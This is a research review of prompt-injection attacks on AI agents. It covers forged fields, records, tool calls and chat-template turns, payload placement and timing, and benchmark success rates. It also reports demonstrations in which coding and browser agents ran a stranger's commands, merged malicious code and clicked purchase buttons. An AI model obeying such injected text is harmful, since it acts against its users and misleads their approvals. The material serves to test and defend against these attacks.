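An attacker can imitate the delimiters of fields, records and tool calls, as well as the role markers of the chat template. The table shows what each imitation could do to the office assistant when it arrives in the body of a stranger's email.

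| Level | What the stranger's text resembles | How the model may read it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | A second "sender" field in the same email | The supplier sent this email | The assistant accepts a delivery date from a stranger |
| Record | The end of one email and the start of another | The inbox contains a further email, from the supplier | The assistant enters the date from an email that does not exist |
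| Tool call with its result | The end of the mail tool's output, then a call to the browser and the page it returned | The assistant has already looked at the supplier's order page | The assistant skips the check and uses the false date |
| Conversation turn | The end of the tool result, then a new message from the user | The user has asked for something else | The assistant sends the stranger a contract |

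Attackers usually use forged fields, records and tool calls for data injection, whereas a forged user turn is an instruction injection. They can also forge an assistant turn, such as a reply in which the assistant has already agreed to help.

A forged tool call lets the attacker invent more than a forged field does, because it can contain a complete result with any sender, price or test outcome. But the attacker must know tags that the agent's users normally never see. *ToFu* (2026) describes a related attack on the harness, in which the payload gets the model to repeat a tool call word for word, which the harness then runs.

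### Trusted and untrusted data

Choi and colleagues base their account of data injection on a distinction between trusted and untrusted data within an agent's data. Trusted data is what the tool or the agent generates by its own logic, such as the tool's name or a web page's address. Untrusted data is anything an attacker can control directly or indirectly, including outside text that a tool passes on with little or no change. A single record can contain both kinds. In their email example, the field names, the identifier and the sender are trusted, while the contents of the subject and body are untrusted.

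Whether a field should be trusted depends on who sets its value. Treating the sender as trusted is reasonable for an authenticated address but not for a display name. The paper's benchmark applies this distinction loosely, because it counts an email's subject among the trusted fields that the attacker tries to corrupt.

In the notation of the first section, an instruction injection makes the model treat the stranger's text *A* as part of the instructions *I*. A data injection makes the model treat *A* as part of the trusted data *T*, as if the mail tool had generated the text itself, so the output is close to LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*)).

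This expression also suggests a control for testing. A tester can put a genuine email from the supplier's account in the inbox, with the same false date as the forgery, and count how often the assistant enters that date. Suppose it does so in 80 of 100 runs with the genuine email and in 32 of 100 with the forged one. The forgery is then 40% as effective as the genuine email. Because the genuine email also fails in 20 runs, some of the forgery's 68 failures have nothing to do with resistance to the attack.

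### Delimiters that a parser would reject

Choi and colleagues found that models can mistake escaped quotation marks for structure, and even characters that were never valid delimiters in the format. They call the technique of injecting such characters probabilistic delimiter injection.

To measure it, they gave six models a single tool result and a question about it, such as who wrote the first comment. The benchmark has 157 test cases. Of these, 112 use JSON, mostly real data from GitHub and Google Workspace, and 45 use synthetic web page data, in which each line describes one element of the page and gives its number. The attack counts as successful if the model's answer contains the injected data. With no defence in place, these were the success rates:

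| Model | JSON, escaped delimiters | Web page data, exact delimiters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The columns differ in more than data format, so they do not show that web page data is more vulnerable than JSON. JSON tools escape quotation marks, which damaged the attacker's delimiters. The web agents in the study do not escape anything when they describe a page, so the attacker could use the real delimiters. The questions also differed. In the web cases the model had to give the number of a button, while the JSON cases included counting events and summarising comments.

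A closer comparison comes from a further test on GPT-5.2, in which the researchers varied the delimiters.

| Data | What the attacker typed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | Escaped double quotes, correct braces | 41.8% |
| JSON | Single quotes, correct braces | 42.6% |
| JSON | Curly quotes, correct braces | 43.3% |
| JSON | Dollar signs instead of quotes, correct braces | 38.8% |
| JSON | Escaped double quotes, parentheses instead of braces | 35.8% |
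| Web page | The exact delimiters | 100.0% |
| Web page | Wrong brackets around the element's number | 53.3% |
| Web page | Dots around the element's number | 20.0% |
| Web page | Curly braces around the element's type | 40.0% |
| Web page | Parentheses around the element's type | 33.3% |

With inexact delimiters in both formats, the ASR was 35.8–43.3% on JSON and 20.0–53.3% on web page data. For this model, most of the gap in the first table seems to arise because the attacker can write exact delimiters. The web figures are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/15, so each probably comes from only 15 attack cases. The JSON figures mostly fit a total of 67 cases, which would put the best and worst JSON variants about five successes apart.

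The high figures are still the relevant ones for assessing a web agent, because someone posting a review on a shopping site can type the exact delimiters.

Choi and colleagues attribute the results to models reading data by likelihood instead of by fixed rules. In JSON, a payload that formed a complete fake record succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 11.8–20.0% for loose fake fields that did not form a valid structure. The choice of punctuation mattered much less. A dollar sign has little in common with a quotation mark except its position around a name and a value, so the model may be recognising the overall shape of a record. This would also explain why escaping gives so little protection, since adding a backslash leaves that shape intact.

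The study did not examine the models' internals, so this remains an interpretation. The benchmark also has no version that presents the same false claim as an ordinary sentence. Some payloads might have succeeded without fake delimiters, because Ye and colleagues found that plainly stating that text came from the user could shift how a model interpreted it internally. A model has little to check such a claim against. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) makes this point about an agent's memory, where a model may flag a claim of authority as apparently forged but cannot verify it from the content alone.

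Choi and colleagues then tested complete agents by adding 108 data injections to AgentDojo, switching its tool results from YAML to JSON, and running the tasks on GPT-5.2. Without added defences, data injections succeeded in 49.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for AgentDojo's existing instruction injections. Most of the defences they tried stopped far fewer data injections than instruction injections.

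The gap between 49.1% and 0.2% is partly due to the age of the attacks. AgentDojo's instruction injections date from 2024, so developers have had time to train models against them, while the data injections were new. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist injections mainly by recognising known patterns. If so, we would expect models to fail on unfamiliar attacks of either kind. The two sets of attacks also have different goals. Some data injections need only put a false statement in the agent's answer, which is easier than making the agent transfer money.

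### Demonstrations on shipping agents

Some web agents in public use were also vulnerable. These agents turn each page into a numbered list of elements, and the model picks an element by its number. In the attack, a product review contained text that imitated a "Read More" button but carried the number of the page's real "Buy Now" button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model chose "Read More", and the harness clicked "Buy Now" because that was the element with that number. The attack worked against Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source extension Nanobrowser, which number elements in order, so the attacker could predict the right number. It failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each element a random identifier.

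The researchers attacked three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) through a comment on a GitHub issue. A developer asked the agent to apply the maintainer's suggested fix. A stranger's comment contained text that looked like a second comment, with the maintainer's name and role, and the agent ran the stranger's command on the developer's machine. The tools that fetch these comments return JSON or plain text depending on how the agent calls them, and the researchers forged both formats.

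The same three agents also merged malicious code. The attacker submitted a pull request, a proposed change to a project, and put in its description a forged tool call with a forged result that showed a harmless edit. The agents had been asked to review the change and merge it if it was sound, but they treated the review as done and merged the real change without fetching it.

Email and chat were also vulnerable. When connected to a mailbox, ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong person as a message's sender. When connected to Slack, Claude Code attributed a stranger's message to the channel's administrator.

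Several of these products ask the user for approval before they act. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but did not say which element. The coding agents repeated the false information in their explanations, for example by describing a malicious package as the maintainer's suggestion. Even a user who read such a request carefully would have had little reason to refuse it.

The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible on real products, but the paper gives no success rates for individual products. The researchers informed the vendors before publishing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. In July 2026 Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid and that his team had not heard of any shipped or planned fix. The site also said that no one had publicly reported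 a real attack using data injection.

### Forged conversation turns

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) studies payloads that imitate the chat template's markers. If a model treats the forged markers as real, it interprets the tool result as ending early and the text after it as coming from the system or the user.

They compared four kinds of payload, which vary in content and format. The content is either a single instruction with a stock phrase telling the model to ignore everything earlier, or an invented conversation that leads up to the instruction. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, in which a user and an assistant gradually agree that the attacker's action is necessary. The format is either plain text or turns marked with the target model's own template. The table gives the average ASR over six open-weight models. The averages for conversations in plain text, and the AgentDojo average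 for conversations in forged turns, are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Payload | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Instruction in forged turns | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Conversation in plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Conversation in forged turns | 52.3% | 39.0% |

The template had a larger effect than the conversation, adding 27–31 percentage points to the ASR of the single instruction and 19–45 to that of the conversation. Without the template, the conversation lowered the ASR on InjecAgent and raised it on AgentDojo. With the template, the conversation added only about seven points on each benchmark, and it weakened the attack against two of the six models on each. The paper reports a strong synergy between the two techniques, but this is clear only on InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, the template added less to the conversation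 than to the single instruction.

The effect also varies widely between models. Forged turns raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.3% to 51.4% for gpt-oss-120b on AgentDojo, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2 on InjecAgent, possibly because Grok-2's template has weak markers. Adding a forged tool call to the single instruction increased the ASR further in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark tested.

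Forged turns are easier to notice than forged data because they tend to keep the agent from completing the user's task. On AgentDojo, average utility under attack was 46% with the plain instruction and 33% with forged turns. Longer conversations reduced utility further without raising the attack success rate.

Part of the effect may depend on the server, since some servers convert a marker typed by an outsider into the reserved token. An imperfect imitation can also work. Chang and colleagues edited a random 10% of the characters in the template, and the attacks still succeeded more often than the plain-text versions on all three models they tested, although some markers would have survived the edits intact. They also tried replacing the template's characters with look-alikes from other alphabets. This version looks closer to the original to a person but produces very different tokens, and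 its attack success rate fell to roughly the plain-text level.

Style alone can be enough to forge a turn, as Ye and colleagues showed with forged reasoning. Their classifiers rated the forgeries 79% likely, on average, to be the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded forgeries.

### When the model's template is unknown

Open-weight models have public templates, but an attacker may not know which model an agent runs on, and the makers of closed models keep their templates private. Chang and colleagues attacked open-weight models using templates from other open-weight models. Averaged over all the mismatched pairs in their results, the ASR was about 11% on InjecAgent, lower than for plain text, and about 9% on AgentDojo, slightly higher than for plain text. A wrong template chosen at random is thus not much use to an attacker. Templates similar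 to the target model's own worked better. On AgentDojo, the ASR against Qwen3 was 47.0% with Kimi-K2's template, compared with 54.8% with Qwen3's own.

Secrecy gave the closed models only limited protection. On AgentDojo, the template of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss raised the ASR against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's template raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemma's template raised it against Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8.2% to 10.3%. The researchers infer that closed models often have templates similar to those of open models from the same developer. They also combined several models' markers into a single wrapper, which outperformed plain text on all three models tested and gave more consistent results than picking one template at random.

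Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) automated the search for a template in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. They generated over 20,000 variants of 78 public templates, first with LLMs and then with rules that changed details such as line breaks and brackets. They then used an optimiser to search for the most effective ones. To avoid running a full attack for every candidate, they used a harmless test of whether the model accepts a forged turn. They told the model to number its replies, then planted a fake second reply in a document. If the model labelled its next reply as the third, it had counted the fake one as part of the conversation. Defenders could use the same test on their own models.

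On AgentDojo, the best templates reached an average attack success rate of 79.8% against seven closed models. Unmodified templates from related open-weight models reached 54.1%, which supports the finding that templates transfer within a model family. ChatInject reached only 38.5% in these tests, slightly below the 39.9% for an ordinary injection without forged turns.

That conflicts with the large improvement that Chang and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different models and baselines. Deng and colleagues compared against the strongest of five ordinary injections, whereas Chang and colleagues used a stock phrase that many models now ignore. The ChatInject figures may therefore overstate the benefit of forged turns over a good plain-text payload. The 79.8% is also the result of an optimised attack compared with unoptimised ones, so it does not measure the value of structure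 alone.

### History

These attacks combine an idea from web security with the way people first prompted language models. SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page, both insert delimiters that a parser treats as real. Ye and colleagues write that early users of language models typed labels such as "User" and "Assistant" to mark who was speaking, and that anyone could imitate those labels. A fake-completion attack inserts an answer to the user's request, so that the task looks finished, and then gives a new instruction. In 2023 the developer Simon Willison warned in a blog post that delimiters would not stop prompt injection. Later attacks on chatbots faked earlier replies in which the model had complied, and Chang and colleagues cite *ChatBug* (2024), which replaced the template's special tokens to get around safety training. According to Choi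 and colleagues, the earlier delimiter attacks on LLMs all copied the real delimiters exactly.

### What the attacker has to know

Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the format of the agent's data, and defend this by describing how they recovered the 13 formats they studied. Eight of these are produced on the user's machine or in public tools. The researchers saw four of the eight in the agent's ordinary output, read one in open-source code, and reverse-engineered three. An attacker can recover them the same way by installing the product.

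A remote server assembles the other five, including the coding agents' tool-call tags and the email records of ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers extracted these formats with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. This is the least certain method, and they say it is not guaranteed to work. Choi told The Hacker News that it had worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini models with varying effort. He also said a company's large and small models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from the small one, which is easier to jailbreak.

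The data format of an in-house agent like the office assistant is harder to imitate, because an outsider cannot install the agent and inspect it. If its mail tool is a standard connector, though, the format of the email records may be public. If the company wrote its own connector, the outsider has to guess the field names. The delimiter tests suggest that a rough guess at the punctuation would be enough, but the field names in those tests were correct, so the results don't show how much a wrong name would weaken the attack.

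For a data injection to work, the attacker must anticipate the task as well as imitate the format. A forged delivery date, for example, has no effect unless someone asks about the delivery. The attack on web agents also requires predicting the number of a particular button, which should be harder on pages that differ between visitors.

For most agents, it is safest to assume that attackers can learn the format, except for new values that the harness generates for each session, such as the random element identifiers in Atlas. An attacker who studies the product beforehand cannot learn those values.

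## Which source and which position the injection is read from

An attacker who can imitate the agent's data format still has to choose where to plant the payload. A stranger could email the office assistant, post a comment on the supplier's order page, or propose a change to the project's README. This choice determines how likely the assistant is to read the payload and may also affect whether the assistant obeys it.

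### The same payload on 36 surfaces

Guo and colleagues moved one payload between 36 surfaces to measure how much the source affects whether an agent follows the injection. They built three testbeds of ten long tasks each, so that an agent would read many surfaces in a single run.

| Testbed | How they built the tasks | Surfaces | Attacker goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2–5 problems from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, joined into one task | 19 files | 7 |
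| Tool use | 6–8 AgentDojo tasks joined into one | 13, including reviews, web pages, calendar entries and shared documents | 12 |
| Workflow | Office tasks that span several applications | 4: a GitHub comment, a Slack message, a page in the Confluence wiki and a ticket in the Jira issue tracker | 5 |

The payload is a note, written as if by the user, with an instruction to do one extra job before the real task. Only the job differs between attacker goals. Code checks whether the agent did the job. The results below are conditional ASRs unless stated otherwise.

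Averaged over all surfaces, the eight agents differed enormously:

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

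Surfaces can't be compared using an agent that never obeys the note, so the detailed results come from GPT-5.4 for coding and workflow and from GPT-4o, a much older model, for tool use. In the coding and workflow tests, the Claude models ran in a different harness from the others, so some of the variation between agents may come from the software around the model.

### Documentation compared with code and data files

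In the paper's best-known result, the GPT-5.4 agent in the coding testbed followed the note 2.6 times as often, on average across attacker goals, when the note was in a documentation file (the README or a to-do list) as when it was in a code or data file.

| Attacker's goal | README | To-do file | Code files | Data files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every file and save the list | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
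| Add a function that is open to SQL injection | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% |
| Copy the system's account file | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Write a biased selection function | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Add a destructive command alias | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Delete the account file | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fetch an attacker's web page and follow it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With every cell weighted equally, documentation averages 21.9% and code and data files average 8.1%, a ratio of 2.7 that is close to the published one. Nearly all of this gap comes from the goals in the top two rows, where documentation averages 71% and code and data files average 22%. For the other five goals, the averages are 2.1% and 2.6%, so documentation was no more effective. I calculated these averages from cells already rounded to whole percentages, so the difference between 2.1% and 2.6% is not meaningful. The README was still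 more effective than code and data files for copying the account file, but the to-do file never worked for that goal.

GPT-5.4 therefore seems to follow documentation more readily only for some requests. A project's README might plausibly include instructions to list files or add a helper function, but not to delete the account file. The source may matter mainly when it is a plausible place for the request. The biased function doesn't fit this explanation well, since writing a function is also ordinary coding work, yet that injection succeeded slightly more often when it was read from code files.

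Guo and colleagues also put the note in two more privileged positions, the end of the user's prompt and the end of a tool description. There it succeeded in 66–100% of cases for every goal except fetching the attacker's page, which reached 3% at most. GPT-5.4 could therefore delete the account file, and often did, but not when the instruction was in a project file. Fetching the attacker's page almost never worked in any position, so its row doesn't show whether the source matters.

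The user's instructions may also have widened the gap. Every coding prompt began by telling the agent to look over the project first, including any documentation it found, which gave the agent a reason to take the README seriously. The README and the to-do file also applied to the whole combined project, whereas each code or data file belonged to one part of it. File length seems to matter less. Across the 15 files that were originally in the repositories, longer ones had slightly lower ASRs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

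### Web pages, emails and office applications

The tool-use results are more consistent across goals, although they are for GPT-4o. The columns group the attacker goals by AgentDojo environment, and the last column is a simple average of the other four.

| Surface | Workspace | Slack | Banking | Travel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and reviews | 64% | 62% | 55% | 61% | 61% |
| Local files and bank transfer notes | 48% | 38% | 46% | 43% | 44% |
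| Calendar entries | 49% | 40% | 42% | 37% | 42% |
| Shared documents | 50% | 25% | 13% | 28% | 29% |
| Email | 26% | 32% | 36% | 19% | 28% |

Web pages and reviews had the highest rate for every group of goals. Email had the lowest average, but the testbed has only one email surface, a fake Facebook notification, so this is little reassurance for the office assistant. GPT-4o may have disregarded the notification because it had nothing to do with the task. An email that appears to answer the user's question about pumps could succeed much more often. Each row is based on one to four examples, so the table compares particular documents as much as kinds of source.

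In the workflow testbed, most of the successful injections against GPT-5.4 had the same goal, getting the agent to copy a phishing notice into its reports. This worked in 23% of cases when the agent read the injection from GitHub, 17% from Slack, 9% from Confluence and never from Jira. No other goal succeeded in more than 7% of cases from any source.

The most effective sources for injection differ by model. GPT-4o was most susceptible to injections in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most susceptible to those in shared documents and calendar entries. For GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, injections were more effective in documentation than in code or data files. In the workflow tasks, injections read from GitHub and Slack were especially effective against Gemini, and those from Slack were especially effective against Grok.

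Guo and colleagues call this pattern the trust region effect, because the agents act as if they trusted some parts of their surroundings more than others. They note that they measured only behaviour, not anything inside the models that corresponds to trust. The GPT-4o results do not fit a simple rule such as "agents trust local files more than the web". *ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark that attacks agents through workspace instructions, emails and web pages, is based on the premise that agents trust external web content less than local material. Its payloads are tailored to each channel, so a difference in results between channels could come from the wording.

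### Delivery and compliance

An agent has to read a payload before it can obey it. Guo and colleagues call these two steps delivery and compliance, and the ordinary attack success rate is their product:

```
ASR = share of runs in which the agent reads the payload × conditional ASR
```

How often an agent reads a source and how often an injection succeeds once read need to be measured separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a high conditional ASR on the documentation files, but it opened them in under 5% of its coding runs, so injections in those files could not have succeeded in more than 5% of runs.

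Suppose a tester gets these results from 100 runs with the payload in the README and 100 with it in a data file:

| | README | Data file |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent reads the payload | 4 | 80 |
| Runs in which it obeys | 3 | 48 |
| Conditional ASR | 75% | 60% |
| ASR | 3% | 48% |

An attacker who could choose between the files would use the data file and succeed 16 times as often, even though the README has the higher measured conditional ASR. The README's 75% comes from only three successes in four readings, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 95%, and the tester can't tell which file's conditional ASR is higher.

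Some sources reach the model without the agent choosing to read them. *Bad Memory* (2026) distinguishes files that the harness loads when a session starts, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex, from knowledge files that other instructions only mention. A payload in an automatically loaded file reaches the model in every session, and it may look like legitimate guidance because these files usually contain project rules. A payload in a knowledge file reaches the model only when the agent follows the reference and reads the file.

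Search tools can filter out an injection before the model reads it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) criticises earlier tests of attacks on search-based systems for putting the poisoned document straight into the model's context. Such tests measure only whether the model follows the injection once it is there. In a real system, a retriever first has to find the document, and a reranker may then move it down the list or drop it. Adding the payload also changes the document's text, which can affect whether the system retrieves it.

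The user's request also affects delivery of the injection. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* compared requests that named a place on a simulated site with requests that gave only the goal. Naming the place generally lowered the success rate or left it about the same, except in the "About" section of user profiles, where the rate rose from 52% to 59%.

A stranger can easily deliver a payload to the office assistant by email, because the assistant searches the inbox for the supplier's name and an email that mentions the name can appear in the results. The assistant reads a payload in the README only when it needs to find the schedule. This makes the README a less likely route for an attack, but that could change if the assistant is given different tasks.

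### Beginning, middle or end

Guo and colleagues placed each payload at the start, in the middle and at the end of the surface that carried it.

| Testbed (model) | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (GPT-4o) | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Workflow (GPT-5.4) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Coding (GPT-5.4) | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |

Injections placed at the end had the highest success rate in all three testbeds, and the paper describes this position as consistently more effective. Only the tool-use gap is large, with a rate 11.7 percentage points higher at the end than at the start. In coding, the difference was a negligible 0.4 points. The workflow rate more than doubled, but from a very low base.

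Mou and colleagues found a similar pattern among the fields of a single tool result. They put the payload that specified a tool and its arguments in the last writable field, the second to last or a random one, and later fields gave higher ASRs. But moving the payload also changed the kind of field it was in, and they did not swap the order of the fields to separate the two effects. If a medical note always comes after a patient's address, for example, the note's higher ASR could be due to its position or to the fact that notes often contain requests.

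Both papers suggest that models give more weight to text near the end of what they have just read. Guo and colleagues explain this as a recency effect, since a payload at the end is closer to the agent's next action. In the inbox record shown earlier, the email body comes last, so the field where the sender has the most room to write is also in the best position for an injection.

Injections placed early in a long document can still work. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks remained effective at the beginning, middle and end of documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Each test was a single prompt, such as a request to review a paper or summarise an email thread, and the default model was small (Llama 3.1 8B).

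Older work on web pages found a different optimum. *EIA* (2024) describes an attack that adds a fake form or a copy of an input box to a page, with text claiming that this is the right place to type. The aim is to get the agent to enter the user's personal details there. The researchers tested it on 177 steps from recorded web tasks and varied how far the fake element was from the real one in the page's structure. These are the average ASRs over three models and three versions of the attack:

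| Position of the fake element | ASR |
|---|---|
| Top of the page | 24% |
| Three levels above the real element | 32% |
| Two levels above | 36% |
| One level above | 39% |
| One level below | 23% |
| Two levels below | 21% |
| Three levels below | 18% |
| Bottom of the page | 6% |

In this attack, the fake element was least effective at the end of the page and most effective just above the real element, where one version succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-4V. The researchers think this is partly because the agent comes to the fake element first and tends to pick it.

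The two attacks aim to cause different mistakes. The note used by Guo and colleagues requests an extra job that has no natural place in the document, so it may benefit from being near the agent's next decision. A fake input box competes with a real one and works best where the agent expects to find the box. A data injection, such as a false delivery date, seems more like the fake box. If so, it would work best next to the genuine date, though nobody appears to have tested this. The web experiment also used models that are now several years old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

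### Earlier or later in the run

Position can also mean when an agent reads the payload, since an agent that makes many tool calls may read it in its first call or its tenth. Three studies have varied this timing, and their results conflict.

Mou and colleagues compared payloads placed at the earliest attack point an agent reached, the second earliest, and a random one. ASR was higher when the agent encountered the payload earlier. Tasks in their benchmark take 15.6 steps on average, so an agent that encounters the payload early has many more steps to act on it.

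Guo and colleagues took one workflow task that required reading four sources and wrote a version of the request for each of the 24 possible orders. They tested each version with the payload in each of the four sources, at three positions within the source and with five attacker goals, for a total of 1,440 runs on GPT-5.4. The conditional ASR was 6.8% when the agent read the poisoned source first, 3.5% when it came second, 5.4% third and 4.9% fourth. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers conclude that read order matters less than which source contains the payload.

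That conclusion is weaker than one would expect from the number of runs. The interval is 4.4% to 10.4% for the first position and 1.9% to 6.2% for the second, so the data are compatible with a twofold difference. With rates this low, the test could detect only a large effect. The differences between sources in the same runs were not much clearer. The rate was 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence and 1.4% for Jira, and even the intervals for Slack and Jira, the highest and lowest, overlap slightly.

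*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* reports by far the steepest decline. Its 20 scenarios each have a planned sequence of three tools, and the payload appears in the result of one chosen tool. The study also tried a fourth and a fifth position, which an agent reaches only by making extra calls. For GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Position of the payload | Runs | Read it | Obeyed it | ASR | Conditional ASR |
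|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the decline occurred because many tasks needed only one tool call in practice, so the agent answered the user before it reached the poisoned result. Even if the conditional ASR had stayed at 67%, the ASR at position 2 would have dropped to 23%, close to the observed 20%.

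The conditional ASR also fell, from 12 successes in 18 readings at position 1 to 2 in 7 at position 3, but these counts are too small to show a real difference (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.18). One of the two successes at position 3 also came from a run in which the agent called the third tool first, so it read the payload at the start. The study suggests that the drop may be due to context saturation, in which the agent has already read two harmless results by the third call, and these keep it focused on the user's task and make the payload less effective. It also lists other explanations, including that the scenarios in which agents reach the third call may differ from the rest.

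The study inferred from the number of tool calls whether the agent had received the payload, and did not check the text itself. An agent that made three calls but skipped the poisoned tool would count as having resisted. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed a payload at any position, partly because it did not always receive one. When the payload was in the first tool's result, the model made no tool calls in 9 of 20 runs, so it never received the payload in those runs.

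The designs of the three experiments differ in ways that could account for much of the disagreement.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Did the source change as well? | Did they exclude runs with an unread payload? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | Which attack point carried the payload | Yes | No | Earlier was more effective |
| Guo and colleagues | The order in which the agent read four sources | No, each source came equally often at each point | Yes | No clear effect |
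| *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* | Which tool's result carried the payload | Yes | No, but the study reports both steps | Earlier was far more effective, mainly through delivery |

The two studies in which early payloads worked better both count runs where the agent may never have read the payload. Mou and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only attack points that agents reached in runs without an attack. But an agent doesn't take the same route every time, and the later an attack point comes, the more chances the agent has to miss it. The earliest attack points in their study may also have been in fields where injections are more effective.

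The length of the run is another possible explanation. A payload stays in the context after the agent reads it, so one that arrives early in a 15-step task can influence a dozen later decisions. In a task with only four sources, it makes less difference whether the agent reads the payload first or last.

Payloads work better late in a tool result but not late in a run, which is what a recency effect would predict. When a tool returns a result, that result is the newest text in the context, whether it comes from the first call or the last. The payload's distance from the agent's next decision therefore depends on its position inside the result, not on the order of the calls. None of the three studies tested this explanation directly. A direct test would keep the source and payload fixed, make sure the agent reads them, and add harmless tool calls before or after.

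The depth study also found that 12 of its 18 successful attacks came from position 1, and it suggests that cleaning only the first tool result would stop two-thirds of attacks with little overhead. That fraction depends on payloads being spread evenly over five positions. The study acknowledges that a real attacker would move the payload to the second result, where the attack succeeded in three of four runs in the file-reading scenarios.

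### Whether attackers can find the best place

An attacker with access to a copy of the agent can watch what it reads. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates this for web agents. It first runs the agent on a harmless task and records the pages it visits and the elements it uses. An LLM then ranks those elements by how prominent they are to the agent and how easily an outsider could exploit them. The system writes a payload for the top-ranked element, runs the task again, and tries another place or wording if the attack fails. It found 44 attacks on four web applications, including three attacks that crossed from one application to another. Since the place and the wording changed together, the results don't show how much the choice of place contributed.

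In a separate test, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick the most promising place for a fixed payload and compared its choices with a fixed ranking of surfaces based on past success rates. With one attempt per case in the tool-use testbed, injections placed using the ranking succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 42% for those placed by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did better than the ranking at some points in the workflow testbed, and the two were about equal in coding. For defenders, this suggests that asking a model which surfaces are most at risk is a poor substitute for measuring how often attacks on each surface succeed.

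The study also compared the effects of placement and wording. Against GPT-4o, moving a stock payload from a random surface to the highest-ranked one raised the conditional ASR from 25.6% to 34.7% on attacker goals outside the training data, and from 38.8% to 77.1% on new user tasks. Replacing the stock wording with wording that another model had learned through trial and error then raised the two rates to 62.7% and 81.8%. Placement mattered more on new tasks, and wording mattered more on new goals.

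A good position was not enough for stock payloads to succeed against a more resistant model. An attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded against GPT-5.4 in a third of 30 new cases. Its payloads imitated a new message from the user and repeated the user's real task, so the extra request looked like one more step. Three stock payloads in the same positions never succeeded, although GPT-5.4 read every one of them.

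## How the user's task and its domain change the outcome

A payload that repeats the user's real task, like those that got past GPT-5.4, only works if it suits that task, so the same email may mislead the office assistant during one task and do nothing during another. Four properties of a task could affect whether an injection succeeds: whether the agent has to choose its actions based on outside data, how closely the payload matches the request, whether the agent can carry out the injected action and still finish its job, and how long the job takes. Most studies change several of these at once, and many report results only by domain, such as email or banking, which mixes the effects of all four.

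### When outside data has to decide the agent's actions

Wang and colleagues distinguish static tasks from context-dependent ones. In a static task, the user's prompt settles what the agent will do. In a context-dependent task, the agent's next action depends on what it has just read. In simplified notation, *u* is the user's request, *o* is a tool result and *a* is an action:

```
Static task:             a(t) = f(u)
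Context-dependent task:  a(t) = f(u, o(t-1))
```

One way to test whether the correct next action depends on the content of outside data is to replace that data with a different honest version and see whether the action changes. When the user asks the assistant to "forward the latest email from Hartmann Pumps to the site manager", the correct action is the same whatever the email contains, but when the user asks it to "enter the delivery date in the schedule", the correct entry depends on the date in the email.

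To study such tasks, Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark with five types of task, each paired with its own attack. The table restates the task types as requests to the office assistant.

| Task type in AgentPI | Request to the office assistant | What the attacker tries to change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name selection | "Use the calendar tool to book the delivery slot" | Which tool the assistant calls |
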